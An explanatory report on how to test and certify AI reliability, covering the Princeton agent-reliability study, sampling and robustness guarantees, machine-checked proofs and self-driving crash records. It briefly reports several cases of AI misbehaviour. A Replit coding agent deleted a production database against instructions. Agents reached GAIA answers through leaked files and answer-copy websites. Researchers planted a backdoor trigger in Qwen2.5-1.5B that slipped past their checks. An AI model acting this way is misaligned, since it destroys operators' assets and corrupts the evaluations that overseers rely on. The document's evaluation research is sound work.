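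In its memo, DOT&E accepts a single pass-or-fail test if the testers can't vary the conditions, or if a system has to meet a threshold and they must assume it is failing until the data show otherwise. Certifiers are often in the second situation. DOT&E is also wary of tests made up only of the hardest cases. In its interim report, the panel had said that testers looking for faults should "rig" their tests in informative ways, but DOT&E warns that if several conditions get harder together, nobody can tell which one caused a failure. Testers also can't calculate which factors to include. That choice takes engineering and operational experience, and the director puts it ahead of any statistical measure.

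### An experiment on 15 AI models

Rabanser and colleagues, whose Princeton University study was discussed earlier, ran the most thorough of this section's experiments on AI agents. They tested six model configurations from OpenAI, four from Google and five from Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. Each model worked inside a scaffold, the surrounding program that gives it tools and returns their results.

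The experiments used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA's questions are conceptually simple for people but require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The experiments used the 165 questions in its validation set, and an answer was marked correct only if it matched the reference answer. They also used 26 verified airline tasks from τ-bench, in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and succeeds if the airline's database ends up in the right state.

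The experiment varied four things:

- **Repetition.** Each agent attempted each task five times. Where a model allowed it, the researchers set its temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero. Any remaining variation came from sources such as rounding errors and server load.
- **Wording.** GPT-4o rewrote each instruction five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. One GAIA question became "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower?"
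- **Tool faults.** The testing software triggered a fault in 20% of tool calls, most often a timeout, a server error or a refusal because of too many requests.
- **Formats.** The software changed how tools present their data, so that "flight_number" became "flightNumber" and 14:00:00 became 2:00 PM.

After each task, the agent rated its confidence in its work from 0 to 100. GPT-4o then checked the task record for rule violations, such as a refund larger than the customer had paid.

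From these data the researchers calculated twelve measures in four groups:

| Group | Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Trajectory, by distribution | Whether runs use the same kinds of action |
| | Trajectory, by sequence | Whether runs take those actions in the same order |
| | Resources | How much cost, time and number of calls vary |
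| Robustness | Faults | Success with tool faults, relative to normal |
| | Environment | Success with changed formats, relative to normal |
| | Prompts | Success with reworded instructions, relative to normal |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether tasks rated 80% certain succeed 80% of the time |
| | Discrimination | Whether successes get higher confidence than failures |
| | Brier score | Calibration and discrimination together |
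| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no broken rule |
| | Harm severity | How bad the violations are when they happen |

Outcome consistency is the average over all T tasks of the squared expression introduced earlier, where pₜ is the share of runs in which the agent solves task t:

C = (1/T) Σ (2pₜ − 1)²

With five runs, a task scores 1 if all the runs agree, 0.36 if one differs from the other four, and 0.04 if they split three to two. An early version of the formula gave zero to every task whose runs did not all agree. Four readers noticed the mistake, and the team corrected it for the final paper, according to the project's public dashboard, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*.

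Each robustness measure is the ratio described earlier, with a cap at 1 in case the agent happens to do better when disturbed:

R = min(accuracy when disturbed / normal accuracy, 1)

The Brier score compares the agent's stated confidence c, on a scale from 0 to 1, with the outcome y, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

P = 1 − (1/T) Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

An agent that is 90% confident loses 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. It minimises its average loss by reporting its true chance of success.

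Rabanser and colleagues define overall reliability as the unweighted average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with the Brier score as the measure of predictability. They leave safety out because the violations that matter most are rare, and an average would hide them. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would still score very well. They want organisations to treat safety as a hard constraint, so that good consistency can't make up for any decline in it.

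The separate safety score has a milder form of the same problem. It is 1 minus the product of the violation rate and the average severity. An agent that commits the most severe kind of violation in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits minor violations, with a severity weight of 0.25, in 4% of tasks. Anyone setting a safety limit should look directly at how often severe violations occur.

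### What the Princeton team found

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small improvements in reliability. The tracker's pages for individual models allow a closer look. These τ-bench results come from Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*:

| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
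|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Consistency | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Predictability | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Robustness | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Safety (separate) | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

Accuracy and overall reliability have different scales, so it is hard to say that one lags behind the other. Accuracy can start near zero, but even the least accurate of the 15 agents, which succeeded on 17% of tasks across the two benchmarks, had an overall reliability of 0.69. A better comparison is how far each falls short of a perfect score. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, the failure rate on τ-bench fell by 48% and the shortfall in reliability fell by about 40%, so reliability lagged only slightly. The evidence for a lag is stronger on GAIA, where Princeton reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors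 but no more reliable.

**Consistency** improved little. Averaged over the two benchmarks, outcome consistency ranged from 0.55 to 0.87, so every agent solved some tasks on one run and failed them on another. Agents were more consistent in the kinds of action they chose than in the order they took them. On GAIA, their use of computing resources also varied a lot between identical runs. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can find more ways to approach a task.

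A later study, Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*, suggests that these failures are less random than the scores imply. In about 74% of cases where a GPT or Claude model passed a task on some runs and failed it on others, all the failing runs made the same mistake. If this holds more widely, developers could look for a specific misunderstanding behind many inconsistent results. Toloka sells data to AI developers, so it has a financial interest in that diagnosis.

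**Robustness** was high for tool faults and changed formats, but the fault test was milder than a 20% fault rate suggests. According to the paper's pseudocode, the testing software retries a faulty call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery, before the agent sees an error. Only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) would then reach the agent as faults. An agent that makes ten calls in a task would see no faults about four times out of five.

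Rewording separated the agents more clearly, especially on GAIA, where scores range from 0.66 to 1.00 according to *Benchmark*, the Princeton tracker's page on that test. Rabanser and colleagues think the agents differ more on GAIA than on τ-bench because τ-bench allows only a narrow range of sensible actions, which limits the damage from a slight misreading. On GAIA, an agent that reads a question slightly differently may start searching for the wrong thing and go further off course with each step.

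**Predictability** improved mainly through calibration. Older models were badly overconfident, while recent ones, particularly Claude models, estimate their overall chances of success more accurately. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5. On τ-bench, Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.41, GPT-5.2 scored 0.57 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.72. On GAIA, discrimination showed no clear progress, and the most accurate agent scored only 0.57.

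A shop that wants its refund agent to pass difficult cases to staff needs an agent with good discrimination, meaning that its confidence is higher on cases it gets right than on cases it gets wrong. An agent that gives every case a 70% chance of success, and succeeds 70% of the time, is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't show which cases staff should check.

Safety improved. Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one rule in 64% of its τ-bench tasks, compared with about 6% for GPT-5.5. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for all models. The AI judge found few severe violations.

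The newest model in the study is Gemini 3.5 Flash, from May 2026. The team hadn't tested Claude Opus 4.8 when it published the final results, and the tracker shows no later runs, so these figures provide no direct evidence about models released in the second half of 2026. *New Paper*, a post announcing the first version of the study, covered 14 models and called the findings tentative. The team reports that the general trend held when it added newer models.

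### Testing disturbances together

The Princeton experiment compares each disturbance separately with normal conditions. It can therefore measure the effect of rewording and the effect of tool faults, but it cannot show whether the two together do more damage than their separate effects would suggest. The missile example shows why such a combined effect could matter.

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) varied task wording and tool faults together. It tested agents on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping, using three levels of rewording and two levels of tool faults, and ran every combination twice. Besides synonyms, the rewording added irrelevant details and had the user correct themselves partway through. Software checked whether each task ended in the right state, for example with the right passenger on a confirmed booking, so the test didn't need an AI judge.

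The experiment's 1,280 runs used Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, both much older than the best models in the Princeton study. Each model ran in two agent designs: ReAct, which alternates reasoning and action, and Reflexion, which adds a step after a failure to review what went wrong.

For Gemini, the success rate was 96.9% with the original wording and 88.1% with the heavier rewording. Gupta reports 84.0% with heavier rewording and tool faults together. In his tests, tool faults lowered the success rate by 7.5 percentage points for ReAct and 10 for Reflexion, a much larger effect than the Princeton team saw. One likely reason is that his software interfered with about 17.5% of tool calls and left the agent to recover without hidden retries.

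The design is better than the Princeton one for finding interactions, but the sample is too small to take full advantage of it. The percentages for rewording correspond to 155 and 141 successes out of 160. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large if the runs were independent, but they all came from the same 20 tasks. Other findings have very little evidence behind them. Gupta concludes that being refused for sending too many requests hurts agents more than other faults, based on 75 successes out of 80 against 77 out of 80 for a mixture of faults, a difference of two runs. Those 77 successes are also hard to reconcile with the large effect of faults in the main experiment. *ReliabilityBench* is more useful for its method than for its numbers, and learning how the disturbances interact would require repeating it with many more tasks and current models.

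### Whether the scores measure what they name

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Their two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do. They used only one scaffold per benchmark, and another might produce a quite different reliability profile, so the results describe particular combinations of model and scaffold. They also ran the models at zero temperature, which may make agents look more reliable than they would be in use, since developers may need a higher temperature to get the best accuracy.

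A deeper problem is that a score may not measure the quality it is named after. For example, Claude 3 Haiku has a robustness ratio of 0.98 on τ-bench, slightly above GPT-5.5's 0.97. But Haiku fails about four tasks in five even without a disturbance, so it has few successes to lose.

GAIA's accuracy scores had a different fault, which the Princeton team describes on the tracker. When the team checked its GAIA scaffold, it found three ways for agents to get at the answers. A file containing the correct answer sat in a folder the agent could open. File names revealed which benchmark the agent was taking. And in many cases agents went straight to websites that had copies of the answers. The team closed these routes before the final runs, but an accuracy score from the earlier set-up could partly reflect skill at finding leaked answers. The check also found errors that lowered scores, including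 a missing piece of software that made agents fail every task with an Excel spreadsheet.

The safety scores depend on GPT-4o's judgement, and the researchers say they still need to validate such scores against human ratings. The scoring formula also labels severity differently from GPT-4o's instructions, which would be a problem even if every rating were accurate. The instructions describe a severity of 6 to 8 out of 10 as "high" and give the exposure of personal data as an example, but the formula treats that range as medium and gives it half the maximum weight. Scores from 3.5 to 5.5, which the instructions call medium, count as low. The finding that most violations were low to moderate in severity therefore depends partly on where the researchers set the boundaries between categories.

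There are also very few violations to average on GAIA, where every agent complied with the rules in at least 98% of tasks. All 15 harm scores on the Princeton page are either 1.00 or 0.50, but one or two tasks can decide which score an agent gets, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean a large difference in safety.

It is still unclear whether any of these scores predict failures in use. Rabanser and colleagues match their measures to real incidents, such as an AI coding agent from the company Replit that deleted a production database against instructions. They argue that testing for severe harm, and for whether an agent still obeys a prohibition when it is reworded, could have exposed the weakness before release. That is plausible, but they matched the measures to incidents that had already happened. A stronger test would be to score agents first and then see which ones fail in use.

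The researchers also answer two objections to the approach. One is that some of these qualities aren't always desirable. A brainstorming tool that gives the same ideas every time is consistent but not very useful, and an agent that always follows the same steps may cope badly with an unexpected obstacle. They reply that users can drop or reweight a measure to suit the job. A shop that uses an agent to handle refunds would want the same decision for the same case, whatever order the agent looks things up in. This is a good answer for the profile, but it weakens the overall score, because ranking agents by that score assumes one set of weights for everyone.

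Rabanser and colleagues answer the other objection, that reliability is the same thing as capability, by arguing that this is true only at perfect accuracy, where an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent. Below that, two agents with the same accuracy can fail very differently. One may fail on the same identifiable tasks every time, so its owner can fix the failures or route those tasks to a person, while the other fails on different tasks in each run.

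The tracker's figures only partly support them. Across the 15 agents, the correlation between accuracy and overall reliability is 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. On GAIA alone, the correlation is 0.76, and two agents that each answered about 26% of questions correctly have reliability scores of 0.82 and 0.76.

Some of the correlation comes from the way the overall score is built. The Brier score, which is used to measure predictability, depends on raw accuracy, although the researchers describe their measures as independent of it. An agent that reported 90% confidence in everything it did would score 0.35, 0.67 and 0.83 for predictability if it had the accuracies of Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 on τ-bench. The real scores were 0.38, 0.69 and 0.84. An agent with no self-knowledge would therefore have made most of the apparent progress in predictability just by getting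 more tasks right. Predictability accounts for nearly two thirds of GPT-5.5's gain in overall reliability over GPT-5.2. The discrimination scores, which rose from 0.41 to 0.72 across the same three models, are stronger evidence that the agents had become better at recognising their own failures.

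## Mathematical guarantees from samples and proofs

An experiment shows how a system performed on the cases that someone tried. A mathematical guarantee also covers cases that nobody has tried, provided that its assumptions hold. Three kinds matter for AI systems:

| Kind | What it guarantees | Inputs covered | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling guarantee | A set of answers contains an acceptable one, or carries a warning, at a chosen rate | New questions like those in the test | The new questions and the test questions are exchangeable |
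| Robustness guarantee | The output stays the same | Every input within a set distance of a given one | The distance captures the changes that occur in use |
| Machine-checked proof | A program has a stated property | Every input within stated limits | The formal statement and the model of the computer are right |

### Sampling guarantees

Charafeddine Mouzouni's *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, written in February 2026 and revised in November, sets out a method that needs only the ability to question a system and read its answers:

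1. Ask the system each question K times. Mouzouni mostly used ten.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing, so that "42" and "42.0" count as one answer, and rank the groups by frequency.
3. Do this for a calibration set, meaning n questions for which the tester can tell which answers are acceptable. For each question, record the rank of the first acceptable answer. If the system never gave one, record the position just after its last answer.
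4. Choose a tolerable error rate α and sort the n ranks from lowest to highest. The threshold M is the rank in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For a new question, return the M most frequent answers.

The last step is called conformal calibration. With 500 calibration questions and an α of 10%, M is the 451st rank in the sorted list. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, GPT-4.1's most frequent answer was right for 474 of the 500 questions, so M was 1 and the method returns a single answer. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic subjects, the most frequent answer was right for only 418, so M was 2.

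The guarantee depends on the questions being exchangeable, which means that every order in which they might have arrived is equally probable. This is true when the tester draws them all at random from the same pool. When the new question's rank is sorted with the 500 old ranks, it is then equally likely to fall in any of the 501 positions. The chance that it falls in the first 451 is 451/501, just over 90%, and ties can only raise this. The argument requires no assumptions about the system, so the guarantee holds even for a system that never gives an acceptable answer.

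The guarantee can hold for such a system because, when M exceeds the number of distinct answers the system gave, the method adds a warning that an acceptable answer may be missing. Mouzouni guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − α, either the returned set contains an acceptable answer, or the system never produced one and the set carries the warning. On HumanEval, a programming test, GPT-4.1 met this condition for 96.3% of problems, but only 70.7% of the sets contained a working program. The warning appeared on 72% of problems. Once M reaches 2, it appears whenever all ten answers agree, even if they are all correct, so it is little help in deciding which answers to doubt.

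The reliability level is more useful to a buyer choosing between systems. It is the number of calibration questions whose most frequent answer is acceptable, divided by n + 1. Across five benchmarks and five models, it ranged from 66.5% for GPT-4.1-nano on MMLU to 96.8% for GPT-4.1 on TruthfulQA, a test of open-ended questions. The level is an estimate and would differ with another sample of questions. Mouzouni calculates that the level from a single calibration set overstates the true accuracy of the most frequent answer 40 to 47% of the time.

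The same count also yields a one-sided 95% lower bound, which extends the zero-failure bound to tests with some failures. This bound is a statistical guarantee because the method overstates the true accuracy at most 5% of the time. The bounds are 1.5 to 8.5 points below the reliability levels. The widest gap is on HumanEval, which had only 82 calibration problems. GPT-4.1's reliability level there is 69.9%, and its lower bound is 61.4%.

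The difference matters most when a system is close to the requirement. Suppose a certifier requires 94% on GSM8K. Three models have reliability levels above that: GPT-4.1 (94.6%), Llama 4 Maverick (95.4%) and GPT-4.1-mini (96.0%). Only GPT-4.1-mini also has a lower bound above 94%, at 94.5%.

Both numbers describe the most frequent of ten answers, whereas most users ask once. On GSM8K, GPT-4.1's first answer was right 93.6% of the time and its most frequent answer 95.6%. Voting helps when the system's most common answer is right, but if a wrong answer is more common, more samples only make it look more certain. Mouzouni also tested the method only on single questions and answers. To apply it to a refund agent, a tester would have to run each request ten times in simulation and decide when two sequences of actions count as the same answer.

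The coverage guarantee is also an average over all questions, so at 90% coverage every miss could fall on the same tenth of a shop's customers. It is an average over possible calibration sets too, so the coverage from one small set can fall well below the target. With 50 calibration questions and a 90% target, the chance that the true coverage is below 85% is about one in nine or ten.

Exchangeability fails if the developer updates the system after calibration, if someone picked the calibration questions for their difficulty, or if an attacker chooses questions after seeing the calibration questions. It also fails if customers start asking a different mix of questions. If the tester knows how much more common each type of question has become, a weighted version of the method can correct for this. In the gift-card example, the correction would work only if the calibration set included gift-card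 requests. Because public benchmarks may not resemble what customers ask, Mouzouni recommends calibrating on a few hundred labelled questions from the setting where the system will work.

The labels must also be correct. The experiment used answer keys or program tests for four of the five benchmarks. Mouzouni separately tested how well a language model could mark answers. GPT-4.1, shown one answer and no key, approved between 38% and 94% of the wrong answers, depending on the test and which model had written them. On HumanEval it approved 91.5% of its own programs, although only 64.6% worked. On a film-recommendation test, only 60% of its verdicts were correct, but its approval rate was close to the true accuracy because its wrong approvals and wrong rejections roughly cancelled out.

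Judging errors on this scale would make a pass-or-fail test unreliable. GPT-4.1 missed 86% of its own wrong answers on MMLU. If a judge missed that many, 299 passes in a row would support a reliability of about 93%, instead of 99%. Judging errors also affect the experiment's best result, 96.8% on TruthfulQA. GPT-4.1 supplied those labels without reference answers, so the figure measures how often it approves of its own most frequent answer.

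### Robustness around an input

A robustness guarantee covers every input close to a given one. The best-known method is randomised smoothing, for which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved a guarantee in 2019 using image classifiers. The user makes many copies of an image, adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, runs the classifier on each copy and takes the most common label.

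Suppose that a share p of all possible noisy copies would get the label "cat", and p is more than one half. The vote then remains "cat" for every image within a distance

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

of the original, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. To find the distance between two images, square the change in each pixel, add up the squares and take the square root. If the tester also knows that no other label gets more than a share q, the radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), which can be larger.

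The proof uses the worst case, which is the classifier whose result is easiest to change by altering the image. Altering the image moves the cloud of noisy copies with it. The worst-case classifier separates cats from everything else along a flat boundary at right angles to this movement. Moving the image by a distance d reduces this classifier's share of "cat" votes to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which reaches one half exactly when d equals R. Every other classifier with the same p keeps at least as large a share.

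The tester estimates p from a sample. If the classifier labels all of 1,000 noisy copies "cat", then by the zero-failure bound p is at least 99.7% with 95% confidence. With σ at 0.5, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, R is then 1.37. In a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, someone could change every pixel by nearly 5% of the full range, or turn one pixel from black to white, without changing the vote. Using 10,000 copies would raise R only to 1.72. Adding more noise raises R if p stays the same, but p may fall because the classifier may not recognise much in a very noisy image.

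The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier's vote, so it doesn't hold if a company tests with smoothing and then runs the plain classifier. It also covers whether the label is stable but not whether it is correct, so a classifier that labels every input "cat" has an unlimited certified radius.

Smoothing is harder to apply to language models because they read tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and nobody can add Gaussian noise to a word. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) identifies this as the main obstacle to using the original theory on text. Researchers have therefore adapted the method, for example by counting substituted words or edited characters instead of measuring distance. *CluCERT* (2025) combines smoothing with clustering and noise removal to give guarantees for language models.

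These guarantees still cover only parts of what such systems do. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) finds that they work best for individual perception components, such as the encoder that turns an image into numbers. It remains difficult to cover a whole system as it generates text and follows instructions. A shop might obtain a guarantee that its spam filter will give the same verdict if a customer changes any three words of a message. But the rewording that made agents perform worse in the Princeton experiment changed most of the sentence, so a three-word guarantee would not have applied.

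### Machine-checked proofs

A machine-checked proof is written in a formal language so that a program called a proof checker can verify every step. Until recently, such proofs required too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026) reports that the proofs run to 180 million lines.

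The libraries already had fuzz tests, which are small programs that feed a library many varied inputs to see whether any of them makes it crash. The project automatically converted these tests into formal specifications, and Claude then proved that the libraries met them. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 entry points, meaning places where a test calls into a library. They show that for any input under 64 MB, the program exits normally without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that the programmer wrote into the code).

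The number of possible files of that size has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never try them all, but a proof covers every one. A proof also avoids the problem that Butler and Finelli described, because it shows that a certain kind of failure cannot happen, so there is no failure rate to estimate. Trying to prove the property also exposed faults that testing had missed. Claude found hundreds and prepared fixes, including one for a memory fault in the library libexpat, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report.

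The checker rejects any invalid step, so people can accept these proofs without trusting Claude, but they still have to confirm that the theorem is the one they wanted. *Updates*, by the blogger gasstationmanager (2026), warns newcomers to Lean, another proof language, against relying on an AI-written proof just because it compiles. It recommends keeping the theorem statements in a separate folder, where people can read them, and using tools that check each proof against those statements.

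The proofs also depend on a model of the computer. They cover code compiled for RISC-V, a type of processor, running in a simplified model of Linux. A shop that runs the same library on an Intel processor uses different compiled code, which the proofs don't directly cover.

A program that never crashes may still be useless. A compression library that always returned an empty file could pass a test that looked only for crashes. OpenNET reports that Claude proved a stronger property, that the Linux kernel's implementation of the zlib compression format conforms to RFC 1950, the format's published specification. This is much closer to what users want, and the proof was possible because the specification already defined exactly what the format requires. Tasks such as deciding whether a customer deserves a refund have no comparable specification.

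Each proof also covers only one program. It does not show how often Claude writes correct code, what mistakes Claude makes without a checker, or whether Claude's next program will be safe. To learn that, a tester would need a sample of Claude's programs, including any whose proofs failed. The same limit applies when an AI model writes both a program and its proof. The program may meet its specification even if the model is unreliable, because the checker rejects bad attempts.

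A proof could still help a shop that uses an agent to handle refunds. Suppose the agent can only request payments, and a short conventional program approves or blocks each request. The shop could prove that this program never pays out more than the customer originally paid, whatever the agent requests. The agent might still refund the wrong customer, but the program would block overpayments, which were among the most common violations in the Princeton experiment.

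### A guarantee that ends at a boundary

Conditions can change after any of these guarantees has been established. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, August 2026) tries to mark where a guarantee stops. It proposes a "competence envelope", the region of operating conditions in which a system's predictions are reliable enough and the explanations of its decisions remain faithful to how it makes them, both at once. The paper measures these conditions by how far the data have drifted, how scarce the training data are, how much of the data someone has corrupted, and how far the hardware has degraded.

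Their envelope is narrower than an engineer's operating envelope, since a system can leave it while still answering accurately. In their main experiment, a simple classifier predicted which of 30,066 messages from Telegram war-reporting channels people would forward widely. The researchers set it to return sets of labels that include the correct one 90% of the time, and accepted coverage of 88% or more. They trained it on messages from January. By May, coverage had fallen from 93% to 82%, and the share of confident wrong answers had risen from 2% to 9%. Cutting the training data from 4,000 messages to 300 barely affected coverage but changed which features the classifier relied on, so it failed the explanation requirement instead.

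The formal guarantee holds only if the data are exchangeable or shift within known limits. Far outside those conditions, it no longer holds, and the system is supposed to decline to answer or hand the case to a person. Shakhovska and colleagues acknowledge that the Telegram data already broke exchangeability after January. Their coverage figures for later months are therefore empirical, as is the boundary they draw on those data. It may also take time to detect that a system has crossed that boundary. Their monitor, which needs no labelled answers, tracked the rise in errors only moderately well on the Telegram data, with a rank correlation of 0.60.

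Shakhovska and colleagues base their case for examining explanations on a theorem. If two models are identical except that one also responds to a feature absent from the test data, every measurement of their predictions on those data will be the same, however large the test. Once the feature appears in use, one model can fail badly. In a constructed example, one model was 82% accurate and the other 41%. The feature could be a hidden trigger that an attacker planted during training. A method that uses only questions and answers, such as Mouzouni's, cannot detect such a trigger unless the test questions contain it. Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that certifying a system against this kind of failure before release requires access to its internals.

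The theorem is correct, but it doesn't show that the researchers' own method would find the trigger. They planted one in a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and attacks using it succeeded almost every time while coverage stayed at 88 to 90%. The explanation check also missed it, because they ran that check on inputs without the trigger. In the Telegram classifier, a planted cue raised the explanation score from 0.10 to 0.18 as attacks became more successful. But the envelope allows scores up to 0.20, so even the most heavily poisoned version would have stayed within the limit.

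### The case for guarantees in regulation

In *Controllable AI*, which applies control engineering to generative models, Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026) argue that regulators and standards bodies could start using guarantees of this kind without a complete theory of AI behaviour. A guarantee comes with a stated confidence and the conditions under which it can fail, whereas a benchmark measures typical behaviour on a fixed set of questions, and developers can tune a model to those questions. Shakhovska and colleagues add that rules for high-risk AI already require robustness but don't provide measures that a company could use to demonstrate it.

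One of the guarantees in *Controllable AI* concerns which outputs a user can steer a model towards. The tester divides the possible outputs into Q groups, for example by how formal the text is, and tries a number of randomly chosen sequences of prompts. To find, with confidence 1 − δ, every group that a random sequence reaches with probability ε or more, the number of trials has to be at least

ln(δ/Q) / ln(1 − ε)

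and no smaller than Q. For ten groups, an ε of 1% and 95% confidence, that is 528 trials. In one test of the model Gemma3-4B, users could steer the formality of its text across barely half of the range after five turns of conversation.

Amo Alonso and Pavone overstate such guarantees when they write that they hold for any distribution of prompts, because their own method draws its starting prompts from a chosen distribution. An output that never appeared in 528 trials may also still be produced by fewer than one sequence in a hundred. A guarantee with that gap is good enough for judging whether ordinary users can get the tone they want, but it is a poor basis for claiming that an attacker can't obtain dangerous instructions, because an attacker will search for the rare sequence that works.

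A more basic objection is that a proved property may not be the one that matters. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable because its customer-service chatbot had misstated the airline's bereavement-fare policy. A proof that the chatbot's software never crashes would not have prevented this. Neither would a robustness guarantee, since the chatbot could have given the same wrong answer to every rewording of the question. A sampling guarantee would have been relevant only if the calibration set had included questions about bereavement fares and someone had checked the answers against the policy.

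Amo Alonso and Pavone partly concede the point, noting that current guarantees cover a single feature or part of a model and have yet to be extended to a whole system. Until then, a regulator can ask for proofs where a requirement is exact, such as a ceiling on refunds, and for lower bounds on reliability from representative samples where correctness depends on judgement. The regulator has to write the requirement first, because a developer who is free to choose the property will tend to choose one that is easy to prove.

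## Records of systems in use

A record of use shows how a system handled the requests people made, including kinds that no tester had thought of. For the period the record covers, nobody has to guess the demand distribution. The record can also show consequences. For example, a test can establish that a refund agent refuses some valid claims, but only use shows how many of those customers complain or shop elsewhere.

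Nobody controls the conditions in which a deployed system is used. If a shop updates its agent in the week of the Christmas rush and failures double, the record alone can't show whether the update or the rush was responsible. Failures enter the record only if someone notices and reports them, and there is rarely a comparison group that did the same work. Self-driving cars are the best case to study because US operators have to report their crashes, and human drivers on the same streets provide a comparison group.

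Records of systems in use can mislead when they are used for a purpose they weren't collected for. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) discusses the disengagement reports that California collected from companies testing self-driving cars. Each company chose its own vehicles, routes and testing strategy, so a low disengagement rate could result from a good system or from quiet streets. California never intended the reports to rank companies.

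### How many miles would be enough

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, worked out how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. They apply the zero-failure bound, treating each mile as a trial. Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so the failure rate F is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. At 95% confidence, the number of miles is

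n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3 / F ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

This is the minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. To show that a fleet's rate λ₁ is lower than the human rate λ₀, with a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the distance is

n = λ₁ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁))²

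If the cars are 20% safer, this comes to 11 billion miles. If they are only 5% safer, it is 215 billion. Injuries are about 70 times more common than deaths, so the distances are much shorter:

| What the miles have to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if no failure occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The fleet's rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
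| A rate below the human one, if it is truly 20% lower (80% power) | 11 billion | 161 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. Google's fleet, the forerunner of Waymo's, had driven only about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode by 2015. Waymo has since driven more than 200 times as far, but mostly while running a taxi service. A record of that length can help a regulator decide whether to let a service continue or expand, but it comes too late to help decide whether to let the service start.

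### Waymo's crashes against human drivers'

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is the newest peer-reviewed comparison from Waymo's researchers. It covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver and sorts crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction compared with the human benchmarks was in crashes between vehicles at intersections.

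Waymo has since applied the same method to 170.7 million miles, up to December 2025, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. The human benchmark comes from police crash records and traffic estimates for the same areas, without freeways. Waymo adjusts it towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and counts every crash in which its car was hit or hit something, whoever was at fault. The ranges in this table follow from Waymo's counts by the exact Poisson method, and treat the benchmark as known exactly:

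| Crashes with a reported injury | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at an intersection | 262 | 10 | 96% | 93–98% |
| One vehicle into the back of another | 102 | 57 | 44% | 28–58% |
| Pedestrian | 66 | 5 | 92% | 82–98% |
| Cyclist | 46 | 7 | 85% | 69–94% |
| Single vehicle | 46 | 2 | 96% | 84–99% |
| Motorcycle | 31 | 6 | 81% | 58–93% |
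| All types, including those not listed | 666 | 122 | 82% | 78–85% |
| Serious injury or death only | 38 | 3 | 92% | 77–98% |

In September 2026 Waymo extended the count to 271 million miles, as Loupia (2026) reports in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. Waymo still reported an 82% reduction in injury crashes, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026).

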